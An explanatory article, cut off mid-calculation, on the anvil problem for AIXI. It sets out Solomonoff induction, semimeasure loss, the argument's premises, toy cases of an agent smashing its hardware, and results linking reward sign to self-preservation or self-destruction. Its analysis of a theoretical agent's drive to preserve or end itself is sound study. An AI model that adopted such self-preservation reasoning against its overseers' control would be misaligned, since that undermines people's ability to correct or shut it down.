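# The anvil problem for AIXI and Solomonoff-based agents: the formal argument and which agents it applies to

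## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and what does a hypothesis say for them?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent learns from the observations and rewards it receives, and acts to maximize its expected total reward. Its learning method comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculations, so nobody can build it, but researchers compare real systems to it and prove theorems about it.

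The anvil problem is an objection to AIXI. A real agent runs on hardware, and an anvil dropped on that hardware would destroy the agent. According to the objection, AIXI's hypotheses predict only what it will receive next, so it has no hypothesis for its own destruction and may treat smashing its hardware as harmless. Whether that follows depends on what the definition allows a hypothesis to contain and on how the agent plans, so the definition comes first.

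### Prediction by weighing programs

Someone walking down a street passes houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number is probably 4, but it could be 5 if the numbers after 1 are the primes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses this example to illustrate Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Epicurus gave the older advice to keep every theory that fits. Solomonoff's theory combines the two by keeping every explanation that fits and giving the simpler ones more weight.

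The explanations are computer programs. Solomonoff induction fixes a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. The machine reads the program's bits from one tape and writes symbols on another, where it can never erase them, and it may go on writing for ever. The prior probability of a string $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

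where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The weight comes from coin tosses. If a coin decides every bit on the input tape, a particular program of ten bits turns up with probability 1/1024, and each further bit halves the chance. $M(x)$ is the probability that a machine fed in this way prints something that begins with $x$. (The sum counts each program only up to the last bit that the machine needs in order to print $x$.) The probability that symbol $a$ comes next is $M(xa)/M(x)$, the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print $a$ next.

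This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and an example with three programs is small enough to work through by hand. Real programs for these tasks would be longer, but short lengths keep the fractions simple.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Share after 1, 2, 3 | Share after 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: counts upwards without end | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/11 | 8/9 |
| B: prints 1 and then the primes | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/11 | 0 |
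| C: prints 1, 2, 3, 4, then loops and prints nothing more | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/11 | 1/9 |

All three programs print 1, 2, 3, so the first three houses leave their relative weights unchanged. The weights are 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64, and dividing each by the total of 11/64 gives the shares in the fourth column. A and C print 4 next and B prints 5, so the mixture gives 4 a probability of 9/11 and 5 a probability of 2/11. The fourth house is number 4, which rules out B and leaves A and C in the same ratio of eight to one. For the fifth house, the mixture gives 5 a probability of 8/9 and every other number a probability of zero. The remaining 1/9 is the share of program C, which prints no fifth number.

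Because the sum includes all programs, the method has a strong guarantee. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states it for sequences of zeros and ones that come from a computable probability distribution $\mu$. At each step, Solomonoff's prediction may differ from the true probability. The squares of these differences, averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ may produce and summed over all steps, total at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Here $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Since the total is finite, the differences must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities, and they do so sooner when $\mu$ is simpler.

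The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero. As Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior.

### Programs that stop printing

Program C illustrates something general. An ordinary probability measure divides the probability of a string completely among its continuations, so that $\nu(x) = \sum_a \nu(xa)$. A semimeasure has to satisfy only the weaker condition

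$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa),$$

which lets some of the probability go missing at each step. The missing part is the semimeasure loss. In the form that Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give it, the loss is one minus the summed chances of all possible next symbols:

$$L_\nu(x) = 1 - \sum_a \nu(a \mid x).$$

After the fourth house, the loss in the example is 1/9. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, trace the loss in Solomonoff's prior to the same kind of program. At each step, some programs print the right symbol, some print a wrong one, and some print nothing further because they have gone into an infinite loop. The loss is the weight of the looping programs. When another symbol arrives, it rules out both the looping programs and those that printed a wrong one.

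No algorithm can find all such programs and leave them out. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may be stuck in a loop or in the middle of a long calculation, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell which. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) conclude in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the mixture has to include all lower semicomputable semimeasures, since nobody can filter the list of programs down to those that compute proper measures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a computer can approximate the values from below with ever better bounds, but cannot in general determine how far a bound is from the true value. $M$ itself is lower semicomputable, because one can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to the estimate of $M(x)$ as soon as it has printed $x$.

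One can still define a mixture without the looping programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, examine this "measure mixture", which removes the contribution of every program that fails to print an infinite string. Unlike the predictions of $M$, its predictions are not limit computable, which means that no algorithm can produce, for every prediction, a series of guesses that settles on the right value.

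Normalisation is the cheaper remedy. It rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to one:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x) = \frac{\nu(a \mid x)}{\sum_b \nu(b \mid x)}.$$

The ratios between the probabilities of the possible next symbols stay the same, and the loss disappears. In the street, the probability of a house number 5 rises from 8/9 to 1, as if program C had no weight. Wyeth and Hutter say that this is the most common proposal for reassigning the lost probability, but that there seems to be no canonical one. Opinions also differ on what the loss means. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, regard semimeasures as mainly a technical device, while Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying.

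### From prediction to action

Unlike a Solomonoff predictor, which cannot influence the sequence it predicts, AIXI can act on its environment. At each time step $t$, it chooses an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the alternating record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

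Hutter describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other cannot access.

A hypothesis about the environment must now allow for the effect of actions, so it takes the form $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, the probability of receiving the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The hypothesis must be chronological, meaning that the probability of the percepts up to step $t$ can't depend on actions after step $t$. For any fixed actions, the percept probabilities must also form a semimeasure, again because some programs stop printing. Such a hypothesis is called a chronological semimeasure. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal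 Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a very small example, in which actions and percepts are single bits and each percept repeats the action before it. If the agent plays 0, 1, 1, this hypothesis gives the percepts 0, 1, 1 probability one, but it doesn't specify how likely the agent is to play 0, 1, 1.

AIXI's beliefs are a universal mixture of all lower semicomputable hypotheses of this form:

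$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

After a given history, the weight of a hypothesis is its starting weight times the probability it assigned to the percepts, given the actions, divided by the probability the whole mixture assigned to them. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting percepts well, and the agent's own actions are never evidence for or against it.

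What remains is to choose. The agent multiplies the reward at step $t$ by a discount weight $\gamma_t$, and the discount weights have a finite sum, so that even an endless stream of rewards has a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The best value that AIXI can expect after a history $h$ is then

$$V^*_\xi(h) = \max_{a} \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, r + \Gamma_{t+1} V^*_\xi(h a e)\bigr],$$

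where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ the bracket and the factor in front of it become easy to read: half the reward that arrives now, plus half the value of everything after it. AIXI takes whichever action attains the maximum, and any of them if several tie. The value of some other policy comes from the same formula, with the action that the policy prescribes in place of the maximum.

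The value on the left appears again on the right, one step later. Expanding it gives a maximum over the next action, then an average over the percepts that may follow, then a maximum over the action after that, and so on. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares this to the minimax search of game-playing programs, which alternates between one player's best move and the opponent's best reply.

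The order matters because the agent can use what it observes before choosing its next action. Suppose a box has two buttons, and one gives a reward of 1 at every press while the other gives nothing. The agent has two presses and no idea which button is which. Its first press has an expected reward of 1/2. The result shows which button gives the reward, so the agent can get 1 from the second press, for an expected total of 3/2. If it had to choose both presses in advance, its expected total would be only 1.

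Hutter's original definition for an agent with no final step alternates between maximising over actions and summing over percepts, places the total reward after the last of these operations, and takes the limit as the number of steps grows. For proper measures this gives the same values as the recursive formula above. Leike and Hutter's paper on computability shows that the values differ for semimeasures with loss, because the original definition counts only the rewards on percept sequences that continue forever. Leike's thesis and the later papers use the recursive formula.

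Replacing $\xi$ with the true environment $\mu$ gives AImu, an agent that has nothing to learn because it knows from the start how its environment responds. Any mistake it makes must therefore come from how it plans or values things, which makes AImu useful for separating such mistakes from those caused by false beliefs about the environment. Leike uses the name only when $\mu$ is a proper measure, while Martin and colleagues also use it for semimeasures.

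Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. One could then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the program, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture, and its weight never falls below $w$ because it predicts every percept with certainty. AIXI follows the program by assumption, so it receives no reward and comes to expect almost none. Once the value it expects from following the program falls below $w$, deviating is better, because deviating has an expected value of at least $w$. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

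An agent is easier to compute if it may fall short of the best value by some small fixed amount. With the recursive formula, such an agent is limit computable. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable variant that bounds the running time and length of the programs it considers.

The definition leaves open the choice of universal machine, which determines each program's length and therefore its weight. For Solomonoff induction, changing the machine alters the number of errors only by a constant, but AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors* that, for an agent with a fixed finite lifetime, there is a machine under which every policy is optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Whether a claim about what AIXI would do is true can therefore depend on the machine.

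### What the formulas assign to percepts and what to actions

Every probability in AIXI's formulas is the probability of a percept. A hypothesis is a program, and it could simulate a whole physical world on its work tape, including a computer in a room. But only the percepts the program prints affect its weight, and only the rewards in those percepts affect the value of a plan.

AIXI's formula assigns no probabilities to actions. It takes past actions from the history and finds each future action by maximizing. When AIXI calculates what may happen ten steps ahead, it assumes that the agent will then pick the best action for whatever history it has reached, and that this action will reach the environment, with no allowance for the chance that the agent does something else.

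In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. They mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running the player. Leike notes in his thesis that this assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for real-world agents, which are part of the environment that computes them.

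## What is the anvil argument, and what premises does it need?

The anvil argument goes back to a blog comment that Fox's wiki entry, *Anvil Problem*, dates to 15 March 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, posted it under the essay "Qualitatively Confused", in reply to a reader who thought that AIXItl would make a working AI given enough computing time. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He said they would do so to test some hypothesis under which this would bring a reward, and would see no danger because they cannot conceive of an outside event that changes their own computation. The comment was a few sentences long and contained no derivation.

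Fox's entry also draws on a 2012 book chapter by Fox and Roman Yampolskiy, which attributes the problem to how AIXI plans. AIXI's definition assumes that the agent will keep choosing the reward-maximizing action up to its horizon (the last step whose reward it counts), even if something has predictably destroyed the machine making the choices. Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that AIXI "would not care if an anvil was about to drop on its head". This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, since an agent that ignores a falling anvil won't necessarily pick one up.

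Bensinger (2014) developed the comment's charge into a dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*. A character called Rob B argues Yudkowsky's case, along with some of Bensinger's own arguments, against Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. The dialogue continues Bensinger's earlier post "Solomonoff Cartesianism", which named three signs that AIXI's design puts it outside the world: it assumes it is immortal (the anvil problem), it cares only about its own inputs, and it does not improve itself. For much of the dialogue, Xia proposes repairs and Rob B answers each by relying on a different assumption, which shows how many assumptions the argument uses.

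### Six premises

Call any action by which the agent destroys the hardware that computes it *smashing*. The agent's *end* is the event after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. In reality smashing brings about the end. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger lists the premises from which it would follow that AIXI smashes anyway, but their reasoning needs six:

1. A hypothesis predicts only percepts, given the agent's actions.
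2. On every hypothesis, another percept always follows.
3. The action channel never fails. Whatever happens, the agent's own maximizing selects each later action, and that action reaches the environment.
4. The bridge rule, which says what part of a hypothesised world is the agent's percept, never changes, whatever the evidence.
5. Nothing the agent has learned attaches low reward to what follows smashing.
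6. Something makes smashing look at least as attractive as not smashing.

Premises 1 to 4 concern AIXI's definition, so readers can check them against the formulas. Premises 5 and 6 depend on what a particular agent has experienced and how much reward it gets in its present situation.

AIXI shares premise 1 with many other models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI "dualistic" and finds that the leading theories of rational agency also separate the agent from its environment. In the comments under the dialogue, Bensinger wrote that such an agent's hypotheses are all about its own states and their possible causes, so it cannot directly represent a world without itself. Another commenter, Cyan, objected that a hypothesis is a program, and a program can model a whole universe, including times when the agent no longer exists. Cyan is right about what a program can simulate, but premise 1 is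 only about the program's output.

Premise 2 is more doubtful. Rob B says that Hutter defined AIXItl so that it can't conclude that it will die. Xia suggests that the horizon might play the role of death, since AIXI disregards anything that happens after it. Rob B replies that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, whereas an accident can destroy the machine at any time. However, AIXI's mixture includes the looping programs, and according to Wyeth and Hutter, one can read such a program literally as describing a process that may stop. Premise 2 therefore fails for the mixture as Hutter defined it, though it holds after normalisation.

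Yampolskiy and Fox rely on premise 3, which is close to the reason Yudkowsky gave. In the dialogue, Xia wants to fit AIXItl with a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors as a 0 or a 1, so that the agent can study its own hardware. Rob B grants that it could learn to predict the scanner's reports. But when planning, it would still treat each future action as the result of reasoning correctly from its memories, because its formula provides no other way to produce an action. It could know exactly which transistors hold its memory and still not expect a blow to them to affect what it does next.

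The bridge rule in premise 4 equates AIXI's percept with the program's output. If a program prints a 3, the agent expects to receive a 3. It can't consider the possibility that the 3 it receives is some pattern of bits inside a computer that the program simulates. *The Problem with AIXI* attributes most of AIXI's trouble with self-knowledge to this fixed rule.

A program might simulate the agent's whole laboratory. To fit the agent's history, it needs extra code that feeds the agent's actions into the simulated motors and copies the simulated camera signal to the output tape. When a simulated anvil lands on the simulated computer, the computer breaks, but the extra code keeps running because it is not part of the simulated physics. The program continues to print percepts, perhaps a black image or static, with some reward attached. It may also continue to move whatever motors are left.

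Because the bridge rule never changes, AIXI also learns less than a person would from what happens to others. People who see someone die learn something about beings like themselves. If one AIXI watched an anvil crush its twin, its own input would continue, as a commenter called cromulented pointed out, and the sight would be one more percept. Another commenter, matheist, proposed plugging the surviving machines into the crushed one's input, so that they could see its observations and rewards turn to garbage. That might teach them to avoid anvils, but by making premise 5 false and leaving the bridge rule unchanged.

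Premise 6 supplies the motive. AIXI has no curiosity apart from its interest in reward, so it would act "just to see what happens" only if some hypothesis predicted more reward than it now gets. In Bensinger's example, AIXI may give some weight to the hypothesis that a heap of reward lies at the bottom of a cliff, and jump to find out. The jump seems to risk little because, by premise 3, AIXI expects to be able to act afterwards and make up the loss if the heap isn't there.

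### Three conclusions

Discussions of the anvil problem often run three claims together. They need different premises, and not all the authors make all of them.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Who asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI cannot express its end | 1 and 2, for the end of its percepts; 1 and 3, for the end of its control over its actions | Bensinger, for both; Yudkowsky, and Yampolskiy and Fox, for control over its actions |
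| AIXI gives its end too little probability | 4 and 5 | Bensinger |
| AIXI acts on the mistake and smashes its hardware | 5 and 6 | Yudkowsky, without conditions; Bensinger, where a hypothesis promises enough reward |

The claim about probability is Bensinger's fallback argument. When Xia offers to add programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, Rob B replies that AIXI would still never expect halting, since a halting rule makes a program longer. Bensinger argued similarly in the comments, writing that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. On this view, AIXI's beliefs after long experience are what matter, and including a hypothesis with negligible weight is little better than leaving it out.

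An agent that can't represent its own destruction may still protect itself. Xia proposes putting a new AIXI through a simulated hell before it receives its body, so that it expects to return there if the body breaks. The agent would be badly wrong about what happens after its body is smashed, but it would still try to prevent that. Rob B objects that the false belief would distort the agent's other beliefs, or that the agent would eventually test it and give it up. Houshalter, another commenter, also argues that AIXI wouldn't necessarily drop an anvil on its head. In Houshalter's view, AIXI only fails to believe that its input can stop, and most people believe something similar about themselves.

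The claim about action is the hardest to support, because it depends on the agent's history and its other available actions. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness describes AIXI's failures of this general kind as "commonly asserted". Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself.

### A toy case

Suppose an agent has a job that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and it could smash its hardware instead. The agent puts all its weight on three hypotheses. They agree about everything it has seen and about the job, and differ only about what happens after it smashes its hardware.

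| Hypothesis | Weight | Prediction after smashing | Reward per step | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | The laboratory carries on, and the agent carries on with its job | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| B | 0.02 | A high reward arrives at every step, whatever the agent does | 1 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.01 | Every later reward is zero, whatever the agent does | 0 | 0 |

AIXI's value is a weighted average of future rewards, so a constant reward of 0.5 forever has a value of 0.5. Smashing has a higher estimated value, 0.485 + 0.020 + 0 = 0.505, so the agent smashes its hardware. It then receives no more percepts or rewards, so the true value of smashing is 0.

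Hypotheses A and B resemble the guesses Rob B makes when Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil falls. If AIXI has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If grit has sometimes clouded its camera, it may expect a clearer view once the lens is gone. It may even expect to lift heavier objects without a clumsy body holding it back. Hypothesis C describes an absorbing zero-reward state, which the agent can never leave and in which every later reward is zero.

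The weights are illustrative. Hypothesis A predicts the same income whether the agent smashes or not, so its weight of 0.97 does not affect the choice. B makes smashing better than the job by 0.5 a step, and C makes it worse by the same amount. The agent therefore smashes because B has more weight than C, 0.02 against 0.01. AIXI's definition alone does not determine which of two such hypotheses has more weight, because that depends on the agent's history and the choice of universal machine.

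#### Without premise 1

If the hypotheses also predicted things other than percepts, such as whether the computer is intact, all three could correctly predict that the anvil crushes it. The agent would still smash, at 0.505 against 0.5, because it values only the rewards in its percepts, and the predictions about those haven't changed. The extra knowledge makes a difference only if the agent's goal or its bridge rule also changes. In the top comment under Bensinger's post, jimrandomh recommends changing the goal, and says that an agent whose goal concerns the state of a modelled world can find itself in the model. If this agent's goal were to get the job done, and it saw that a crushed computer does no work, hypothesis A would count against smashing.

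#### Without premise 2

If percepts can stop, C can be reinterpreted as the hypothesis that they do. AIXI's recursive formula adds nothing for percepts that never arrive, so C still contributes 0 and the value of smashing is still 0.505. The agent therefore smashes its hardware even though it can now express the end of its percepts. Normalisation restores premise 2. It removes C and divides its weight between A and B in proportion to their own weights, which raises the value of smashing to 0.505/0.99, or about 0.510.

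Bensinger would not accept that such a hypothesis fully expresses the agent's end. In the comments, Bensinger wrote that a halting program predicts how everything, including AIXI, could end, rather than how the world would look without AIXI. The difference doesn't affect this agent's choice, since the agent would get no reward in either case.

#### Without premise 3

Under A, the agent earns 0.5 after smashing its hardware because it keeps doing its job. If it instead expected none of its actions to get through after the smashing, A would predict a reward of 0 because the job would go undone. Only B would then favour smashing, the value of smashing would be 0.02, and the agent would stay at work. AIXI's existing definition allows much the same prediction, since a program can ignore every action after the anvil lands. An agent that cannot doubt that it will keep maximizing may therefore still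 expect its maximizing to become useless.

#### Without premise 4

Suppose the agent can also consider other bridge rules, including one that places its percepts in the memory of a particular computer. This requires dropping Premise 1 as well, because the new rule has to refer to a place in a modelled world. The agent has seen other computers stop working after a heavy blow, and it can now apply this to itself. If all of A's weight moved to a version of A with the new rule, smashing would again be worth 0.02. If only a twentieth of the weight moved, the value would fall to about 0.481, which is already less than the reward for the job.

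#### Without premise 5

The agent's history could include damage that cost it reward. Xia suggests that engineers could lower the reward a little as the agent begins to lift the anvil, or fix a magnet to one of its fuses and let it notice that its right arm slows down. The commenter itaibn0 imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Whenever one breaks, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place, and it might infer that losing all of them would leave it unable to see or act anywhere.

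Experience of this sort moves weight from A to C. When C's weight reaches 0.02, smashing and working are each worth 0.5. When it reaches 0.10, smashing is worth 0.46. The correct weight for C, "no more reward", is 1, so the agent can be safe while still being very wrong.

Rob B raises three objections to training by punishment. First, the agent would learn what its programmers think is deadly, and would not fear a danger they overlooked. Second, small, passing punishments would not teach it to fear an endless run of zeros. Third, it would notice that punishment comes when human hands approach a button, so it might try the cliff edge when nobody was there. The first and third objections are weaker when the loss comes from the damage itself, as with the slow arm or the dark camera, because that happens whether or not anyone is watching.

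The objection about endless zeros is harder to avoid, because every earlier run of low reward came to an end. How much this matters depends on the discounting. With discount weights of $2^{-t}$, the first ten steps after smashing carry more than 99.9 per cent of the weight of all the steps that follow it, so an agent that expected ten zeros would avoid smashing almost as firmly as one that expected zeros for ever. An agent that gave more weight to the distant future would have to learn to expect a longer run of zeros.

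#### Without premise 6

If all of B's weight moves to A, the value of smashing falls to 0.495, and the agent stays at work. When no hypothesis predicts an improvement from smashing, any positive weight on C prevents it. If C had no weight either, the two options would tie at 0.5, and AIXI's definition would allow either one. This tie is the indifference that Yampolskiy and Fox describe.

The motive also depends on how much reward the job gives. Suppose the job gives a reward of $p$ per step, and A predicts the same reward after smashing. With B included again, the value of smashing is $0.97p + 0.02$, which exceeds $p$ only if $p$ is less than two thirds. An agent whose job gives 0.9 per step would value smashing at 0.893 and keep working, even though it has exactly the same beliefs about the anvil as the agent that smashes.

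## Can AIXI represent the end of its own percepts, and what value does it give that end?

Premise 2 of the anvil argument, that another percept always follows, is false for the mixture Hutter defined, because the mixture includes programs that loop forever without printing another percept. Some loop only after a particular action, including one that simulates the agent's laboratory, prints what the camera would show, and stops printing once the anvil has landed. Like every program in the mixture, it has positive weight. It is harder to say whether the lack of further output amounts to a belief about the agent's end, and how much it lowers the value of a plan.

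### Death as missing probability and death as endless zeros

Martin and colleagues give two definitions of an agent's death. Under the first, the agent dies at step $t$ if the environment $\mu$ produces no percept $e_t$, so its chance of dying is the semimeasure loss at that step. If only two percepts can follow an action, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the agent dies with probability 0.2. Without $e_t$, the agent also can't choose $a_{t+1}$, because after the first step its policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept. (An agent that also predicts its own actions can lose probability at those points too, but AIXI doesn't assign probabilities to its actions.) The definition can fit any series of death probabilities, since infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

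The second definition uses an absorbing state. The agent is in a death-state if, whatever it does from then on, the environment produces the same "death-percept" $e^d$ at every step with probability one. The reward $r^d$ in this percept determines the value the agent assigns to dying. The observation in the percept is irrelevant, because the agent can no longer change anything.

To connect the definitions, Martin and colleagues turn any environment $\mu$ into a new environment $\mu'$ in four steps:

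1. Add the death-percept to the set of percepts, with a reward of 0.
2. Leave the probability of every ordinary percept as it was in $\mu$.
3. Give the death-percept exactly the probability that $\mu$ loses.
4. Once the death-percept has appeared, give it probability one at every later step.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ always add up to one, so $\mu'$ is a proper measure. Theorem 5 of the paper states that every policy has the same value in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$ after every history possible in $\mu$. The proof first considers futures made up only of ordinary percepts, which have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. Futures that contain the death-percept add nothing to the value in either environment, because their rewards in $\mu'$ are zero from that point on and $\mu$ gives them no probability.

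Suppose a job pays 0.5 at every step, but at each step there is a one-in-five chance that no percept arrives. With discount weights of $2^{-t}$, the value $V$ of staying in the job satisfies

$$V = \tfrac{4}{5}\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 V\right),$$

which gives $V = 1/3$. In $\mu'$ the right-hand side gains one more term, one fifth times zero, and the answer is the same. An agent that models its environment with semimeasures therefore behaves as if death paid a reward of zero for ever, although that number appears nowhere in its definition.

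*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also assigns missing probability to an extra symbol outside the alphabet. In *The Problem with AIXI*, two years before the paper by Martin and colleagues, Xia proposes adding a symbol 2 to the programs' zeros and ones and treating it as "DEATH". Rob B answers that the label changes nothing if the agent still predicts zeros and ones after the 2. Xia then suggests deleting every hypothesis on which anything but DEATH follows DEATH, which has the same effect as step 4, and remarks that one might as well add Turing machines that halt. Hutter's mixture doesn't need this addition, because a looping program prints the same output as one that halts.

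The construction does have a limit. AIXI's mixture contains only lower semicomputable hypotheses, and a lower semicomputable measure is always computable, a standard result that Leike and Hutter use in their paper on computability. So $\mu'$ can belong to the class only if someone could compute the loss of $\mu$, and for many looping programs nobody can. A program that stops at a recognisable event, such as the landing of the anvil, is easy to convert. The programmer replaces the stop with an instruction to print a black image and a reward of zero for ever. (This uses an ordinary percept instead of a new one, so zero must be among the possible rewards.)

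That conversion matters for normalised AIXI because normalisation removes the chance that percepts stop but keeps the hypotheses on which black images and zeros arrive for ever, since they lose no probability. A normalised AIXI can therefore still expect smashing its hardware to be disastrous, though it may expect this less strongly. Suppose an agent assigns weight 1/2 to receiving no percepts after smashing its hardware, 1/4 to receiving a reward of zero for ever, and 1/4 to receiving a reward of one for ever. Smashing is then worth 1/4 per step without normalisation and 1/2 with it, because normalisation doubles the two remaining weights. If working gives a reward of 0.4 per step, the unnormalised agent keeps working and the normalised agent smashes its hardware.

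Xia also suggests making the zeros dominate by deleting every hypothesis on which the reward stays above the minimum after a reliable sign of imminent death. Rob B objects that AIXI's definition gives no way to specify this rule except by listing in advance every pattern of pixels that a camera might record just before a fatal accident.

Theorem 5 is about value and does not establish how much weight AIXI gives to hypotheses in which its percepts end. That weight may be very small, since Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the loss tends to zero along the history it actually experiences.

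### Is a silent program a world without the agent?

Bensinger objected that halting programs predict the end of everything, whereas the agent needs to represent the world going on without it. This objection fits programs that literally halt, but it fits looping programs less well because they may still be computing. Such a program could describe a world without the agent. After the simulated anvil lands, it could go on simulating the laboratory on its work tape, with staff sweeping up the pieces and installing a new machine, and never print another symbol.

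In the comments under *The Problem with AIXI*, Cyan traced the disagreement with Bensinger to the distinction in Bayesian statistics between a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each model given the data, and a posterior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next observation. AIXI's forecasts are posterior predictive distributions and concern only percepts, but the models behind them can be about anything.

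Bensinger's objection still partly holds, because AIXI ignores what happens on the work tape. Suppose one program halts when the anvil lands, while another goes on to simulate a century of laboratory life without producing any more output. If they agree about everything before the anvil lands, they assign the same probability to every sequence of percepts, so they are the same chronological semimeasure and give every policy the same value. Bensinger wants an AI's beliefs to be about the world outside it, because people build an AI to improve that world. An agent tasked with leaving the laboratory in good order after its own end would need to tell the two programs apart.

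A reward maximizer has no such need. Cyan wrote that people cannot really grasp what it is like not to exist, but they do know that they will no longer learn or act after death. According to Cyan, this knowledge would be enough for an AI too. It is enough to refute premise 2, which is only about whether percepts continue.

### Why the sign of the rewards matters

The end of an agent's percepts has value zero, so whether it is good or bad depends on the value of the agent's other options. Martin and colleagues calculate the value of death for AImu, the agent that knows its true environment. If an action leads to certain and immediate death, every percept after it has probability zero, so the value formula multiplies every reward by zero and the action has value zero. They assume that at least one action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting choice.

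If no reward is ever negative, that other action must be worth more than 0, so AImu will not take the deadly one (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of another percept is worth less than 0, so AImu takes a deadly action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

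In most of reinforcement learning, this shift in the scale would have no effect. Leike and Hutter note that rescaling the rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the environment is a proper measure. To see why loss makes a difference, add a constant $c$ to every reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ then changes by $c\,S^\pi$, where

$$S^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma_i \Pr(\text{percept } i \text{ arrives under } \pi).$$

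$S^\pi$ is the share of the discounted future in which the agent can expect to be receiving percepts. In a proper measure it is 1 for every policy, so adding a constant to every reward shifts all values equally and preserves their order. In a semimeasure that loses probability, $S^\pi$ differs between policies. Adding a positive constant then favours policies that keep the agent going, and adding a negative one favours policies that end it sooner. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still preserves the order, because the end of percepts keeps its value of zero.

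Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards can be used to set how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself as soon as it was capable enough to succeed, which might stop it before it became dangerous to people. Nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself would be a serious design problem.

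The theorems also help locate the fault that the anvil argument alleges, because AImu plans as AIXI does but has no false beliefs about its environment. If that environment stops producing percepts when an anvil lands on the agent, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, AImu will step out of the way whenever staying put means certain death and stepping aside offers any reward. Yampolskiy and Fox blamed AIXI's supposed indifference on how it plans, but this planning formula does not by itself produce indifference. If an AIXI with the standard rewards stood still under the anvil, it would do so because of its beliefs.

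### The perilous environment

Theorem 7 covers only death that is certain and immediate. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, death is only a risk. The agent has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $2^{-t}$.

Always choosing the safe action gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. With the risky action, the first reward arrives with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so always choosing it is worth

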